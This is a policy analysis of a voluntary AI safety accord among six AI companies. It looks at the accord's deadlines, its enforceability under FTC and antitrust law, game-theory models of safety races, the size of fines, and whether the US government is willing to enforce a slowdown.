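1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
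3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

One critic used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the critic points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" set up the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

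In another, slightly firmer sentence, quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But they don't say when they will do it or how well.

The law also requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord does poorly on all four counts. It has no penalties and no supervising agency. The National Law Review notes that it also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

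The Accord may also require little beyond what the companies were already doing. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, claims that every signatory already had all four layers. If so, the agreement is shallow, and good compliance would be weak evidence that the companies would accept a real limit. But the claim is probably overstated, since the companies later needed a deadline to form internal teams and hire auditors.

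### The deadlines set in December

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the six companies set the first dates for carrying out the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The commitments below come from the White House statement, as reported by CNA.

| Commitment | Deadline | Who could notice a breach | What remains unclear |
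|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Anyone | How detailed the process has to be |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Employees and the auditor | How large or independent it has to be |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The government, or anyone if the company names the auditor | Who qualifies and what access they get |
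| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The auditor | Who decides what the minimum is |
| Aim to have a board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The directors | Whether a company that tried and failed has broken its word |

These dates make some breaches much easier to detect. A company that has announced nothing by New Year's Day will have missed a deadline, and a journalist could discover this without access to a data center. The quality of the controls matters far more but is harder to assess. To judge it, outsiders have to rely on an auditor whom the company chooses and pays.

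The Accord also provides for audit reports to go to each company's own board, but not to its competitors. If an auditor found that Meta's controls did not work, Google and OpenAI might never learn of the breach, and so could not respond to it. The Accord is therefore closer to six separate promises of good management than to an agreement in which each company's restraint depends on the others'.

The signatories promise to monitor their models and fix problems, but not to stop training in the meantime. Even a perfect audit would therefore not slow them down. A company that complies gives up little of what it could gain by racing, so the lack of penalties may not matter much for this agreement, though it would matter a great deal for an agreement to pause.

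### Could a broken promise count as deception?

American law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. The FTC has often brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It could in principle bring a similar case against an AI company that told customers an independent auditor was checking its models when none was. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them.

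An AI company cannot easily deceive anyone by saying what it believes companies should do. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much easier to prove false, so the December deadlines may have given the FTC stronger grounds for action than the Accord itself.

The idea also fits the FTC's current priorities. The law firm briefing *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* (Holland & Knight) reports that the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A White House task force, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as a vice chair, is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI.

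But deception law usually works slowly. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking its privacy promises, and the case ended in an order on its future conduct. In 2019 the company paid a $5 billion penalty for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking a later order or rule. A breakout in AI could be decisive long before such a case led to a penalty.

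Deception law also doesn't apply to a company that makes no promise, such as one that attended the White House meeting and did not sign. A signatory could openly drop its commitment and then race without deceiving anyone. If companies expect the FTC to hold them to precise promises, some will prefer vague ones. Lima-Strong (2026), reporting in *Transcript* from a Senate hearing in April, quotes Ferguson himself as saying that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator".

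### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, two weeks before the Accord, Amodei published a more ambitious proposal in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight describe the proposal's three steps in an analysis of what the law would allow.

The first step is to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do. They would check that the company follows its safety procedures and report incidents as they happen. An organization such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could do this. Amodei compared these evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, while an invited evaluator can only report.

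In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, if a model could break into computer systems on its own at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue training or release it. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

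The third step would extend coordination to countries that are not democracies, including China. It would need inspections, and Amodei considers it the hardest.

The first step requires no agreement between competitors, because a company can admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals do. In the second step, the companies would restrain one another, using tools that "Pacing the Frontier" says do not exist yet. Such coordination may also be illegal in the United States.

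### Why competition law gets in the way

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning they will not consider any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

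A pause could look very much like a limit on output, since the companies would agree to produce new models more slowly. If a court saw it that way, Holland & Knight think a safety argument would be unlikely to persuade the court to allow it. They contrast a pause with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which a court would probably view more favorably.

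The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could argue that losing control of a superintelligence is a much greater risk than a badly designed bridge, but they would still be asking a court to accept the same kind of argument.

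The law also interferes with most of what the companies would need to do to keep a pause stable.

| What the agreement needs | How it could be done | The legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A common limit | Each company promises not to exceed a certain amount of training | It may count as an illegal limit on output |
| Monitoring | The companies tell each other about their training plans | Sharing such plans can help competitors collude |
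| A joint penalty | The others refuse to sell chips or computing power to a violator | It may count as an illegal boycott |
| A separate response | Each company decides for itself to resume training | Little, if the companies have not agreed on it |

Legally, the safest response is therefore to threaten to race, but that threat is weak when a company would rather hold back alone than join a race. A neutral inspector could reduce the risk from monitoring by telling each company only whether the others had complied, though this would not make the limit itself legal.

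An agreement between companies to slow AI development is, in economic terms, a cartel like the one Green and Porter modeled. Competition law is designed to make such arrangements unstable, so it makes a pause unstable too.

#### Proposed safe harbors

A safe harbor, a rule that protects certain conduct from legal liability, already exists for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities in advance face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight thinks this protection is only partial. It may cover joint work on safety, but an agreement to do less research is not a research venture.

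AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Judging by the headline, the administration suspects them of wanting to keep competitors out. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that the companies have more room to coordinate than this debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

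A company can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favorable answer would not stop a private party from suing. That answer may be enough for sharing test results, where nobody has much reason to sue, but it would be weak protection for a pause that cost customers or chip makers billions of dollars.

A regulator could also cap how much training each company does. The companies would then be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other. Amodei's essay mentions government mediation as well as antitrust waivers. Officials mediating the talks could check that the companies discuss training limits and not prices.

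### Promises that depend on a rival

A company can also promise restraint without any agreement, but it must then decide what to do if its competitors don't follow. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Under earlier versions, it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, almost regardless of what others did. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

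In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that holds back unconditionally gives its rival a reason to race. If the company promises to hold back only as long as its rival does, and both can respond quickly, the rival has to choose between both holding back and both racing.

A promise to pause if a rival pauses is different from a promise to pause if the company is far enough ahead. Suppose two companies each promise to pause only while they have a three-month lead. If they are one month apart, neither pauses, although both might want to. If one is four months ahead, it pauses until its lead shrinks to three months, then resumes. Requiring a lead protects a company from being overtaken, but it does not produce a pause when the race is closest.

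Anthropic's delay in November suggests that the company will sometimes wait even when it has little or no lead. That is encouraging, but its competitors can't count on such delays because the policy doesn't require them.

A company's promise to act only if a rival does the same can raise legal problems. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against the advertising company Valassis, whose chief executive had used a public conference call to propose ending a price war if its only competitor did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the competitor had not agreed. An AI developer's offer to pause if its rival pauses is similar, though a regulator might well treat safety differently from advertising prices.

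### When voluntary commitments are enough

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues have studied how developers might behave if they learn from experience rather than calculate the best strategy in advance. In their evolutionary models, many developers compete in races, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well. *To Regulate or Not* (2020) describes the basic race.

Two developers compete for a large prize. Each can take precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it has a disaster and loses everything it gained. If both work at the same speed, they share the prize. Setting aside the smaller costs and profits along the way, and measuring payoffs per unit of time with the whole prize at the careful pace counted as 1, the payoffs are:

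- C = 0.5
- T = (1 − p) × s
- R = (1 − p) × s / 2
- S = 0

With s = 1.5, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster.

| Risk of disaster (p) | C | T | R | What developers end up doing | What would be better for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Skip precautions | Take precautions |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Skip precautions | Take precautions |
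| 85% | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.11 | Take precautions | Take precautions |

When p is 70 percent, this is an assurance game, because C is higher than T. Developers still skip precautions, because a developer that is equally likely to meet a rival that takes precautions or one that skips them averages 0.34 by skipping them and 0.25 by taking them. Developers do better together by taking precautions if p is above 1 − 1/s, but they learn to take them only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, regulation is therefore useful when p is between 33 and 78 percent. It is unnecessary when p is higher. When p is lower, a penalty for skipping precautions would make developers slower and worse off.

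A regulator may not know which range of risk applies. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding commitment. Other developers or an institution could then sanction only those that break it. In the model, this leads to good outcomes at every level of risk.

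A simplified version with the same payoffs shows why. Suppose developers that sign take precautions with each other but race against anyone who has not signed. At a 50 percent risk, two signatories that comply get 0.5 each and an outsider gets 0.38, so signing is better. A developer that signs and cheats gets 0.75, so a sanction of more than 0.25 deters cheating. At a 20 percent risk, outsiders get 0.60 by racing each other, so nobody signs and the rules have no effect.

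The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. At a 20 percent risk, two developers that skip precautions together gain 0.2 more than two careful ones, but they also cause 0.6 disasters per unit of time. If the harm to other people from each disaster is greater than a third of the prize, taking precautions is better. A loss of control over a superintelligence would do far more harm than that, so the warning about over-regulation applies better to ordinary AI products.

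Voluntary commitments also need a credible sanction, and the Accord has none. Competition law may prevent companies from punishing each other, so the government is the institution most likely to punish violations.

### How large a fine has to be

Some governments can already fine AI companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

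A fine usually leaves the company with whatever it gained from the violation. It therefore deters a violation only if the probability of having to pay is higher than the gain divided by the fine. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. That could deter a violation worth $100 million if the company had at least a 7 percent chance of having to pay, but it could not deter one worth $10 billion even if the company was certain to pay. The New York fine could not deter a first violation worth more than $1 million.

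This comparison is a little unfair to New York, because a company may gain very little by reporting an incident late. The fines could well be large enough to enforce the law's duties but much too small to enforce a pause. An investigation may also hurt a company in other ways, such as by worrying its customers.

For a serious violation, an order that takes away the gain would work better than a fine. The European Commission can require a company to restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it. This removes the profit from sales, but the company might still use the model internally to develop the next one, and most of the advantage may come from that use. To enforce a pause, a regulator would need the power to stop training and internal use, and a way to detect them.

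### Do the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

AI Central argues that the largest companies want regulation because they can afford it. They already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while a small competitor would have to pay for all of these. If Congress turned the Accord into law, the six signatories would have written the rules and would already meet them. Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

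This suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption that let the leading companies agree on how fast to develop AI could easily help them keep prices high, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had paused for safety or for profit. But a company can both fear a catastrophe and want to protect its market share, and its motives don't determine whether the rules are good.

Lawmakers can limit the harm to competition by applying the strictest duties only to developers above a certain size or to the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway. As algorithms improve, though, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold and accept more harm to competition.

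The government could also use companies' requests to judge their motives. Officials could offer to set a limit that binds the leading companies most tightly, without permitting the companies to make agreements among themselves. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe should be willing to accept this, while one that wants a cartel would keep asking for that permission. A sincere company might still object to a badly designed limit, so officials would also need to consider its reasons.

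Other critics think the companies face too little regulation. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). AI Central points out that the Accord asks for less than the signatories had publicly demanded. This fits awkwardly with its own theory, because binding rules would have done more to keep out competitors.

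### When the government wants speed

A government can punish a company more easily than another company can, but it must also be willing to. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reports that when Trump signed an order in December 2025 to limit AI regulation by US states, he said there would be "only one winner", probably the United States or China. A government that believes this would see slowing down one of its own companies as a loss to itself, so its threat to enforce a pause may not be credible.

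The pressure for speed has already weakened one proposal. In May 2026, the White House postponed an order on testing new models because Trump worried that it would reduce the American lead over China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release. The order he signed in June gives it up to 30 days, and only if the company volunteers, and does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

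But the government did eventually sign an order, after federal officials were alarmed by Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company limited its release. A government that wants AI to develop quickly may therefore still enforce rules against dangers it can see, such as models that hack into other systems, but it is much less likely to enforce a general slowdown.

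Enforcement can also be selective. The June order gives officials a say in which outside partners get early access to new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears the administration could use this power against companies it is in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued. A company that expects punishment whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

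Separate enforcers would make an agreement less dependent on one government's wishes. The European Union can fine American companies that sell there, and New York will soon be able to fine large developers. But the December 2025 order also directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and federal officials can press other governments to relax theirs.

The administration has not settled its position. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has commissioned a report on risks that include "model control and accountability". The 120 days run out in mid-February, after the deadlines agreed in December, so the task force will know whether the six companies met those deadlines before it decides whether to recommend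 anything stronger.
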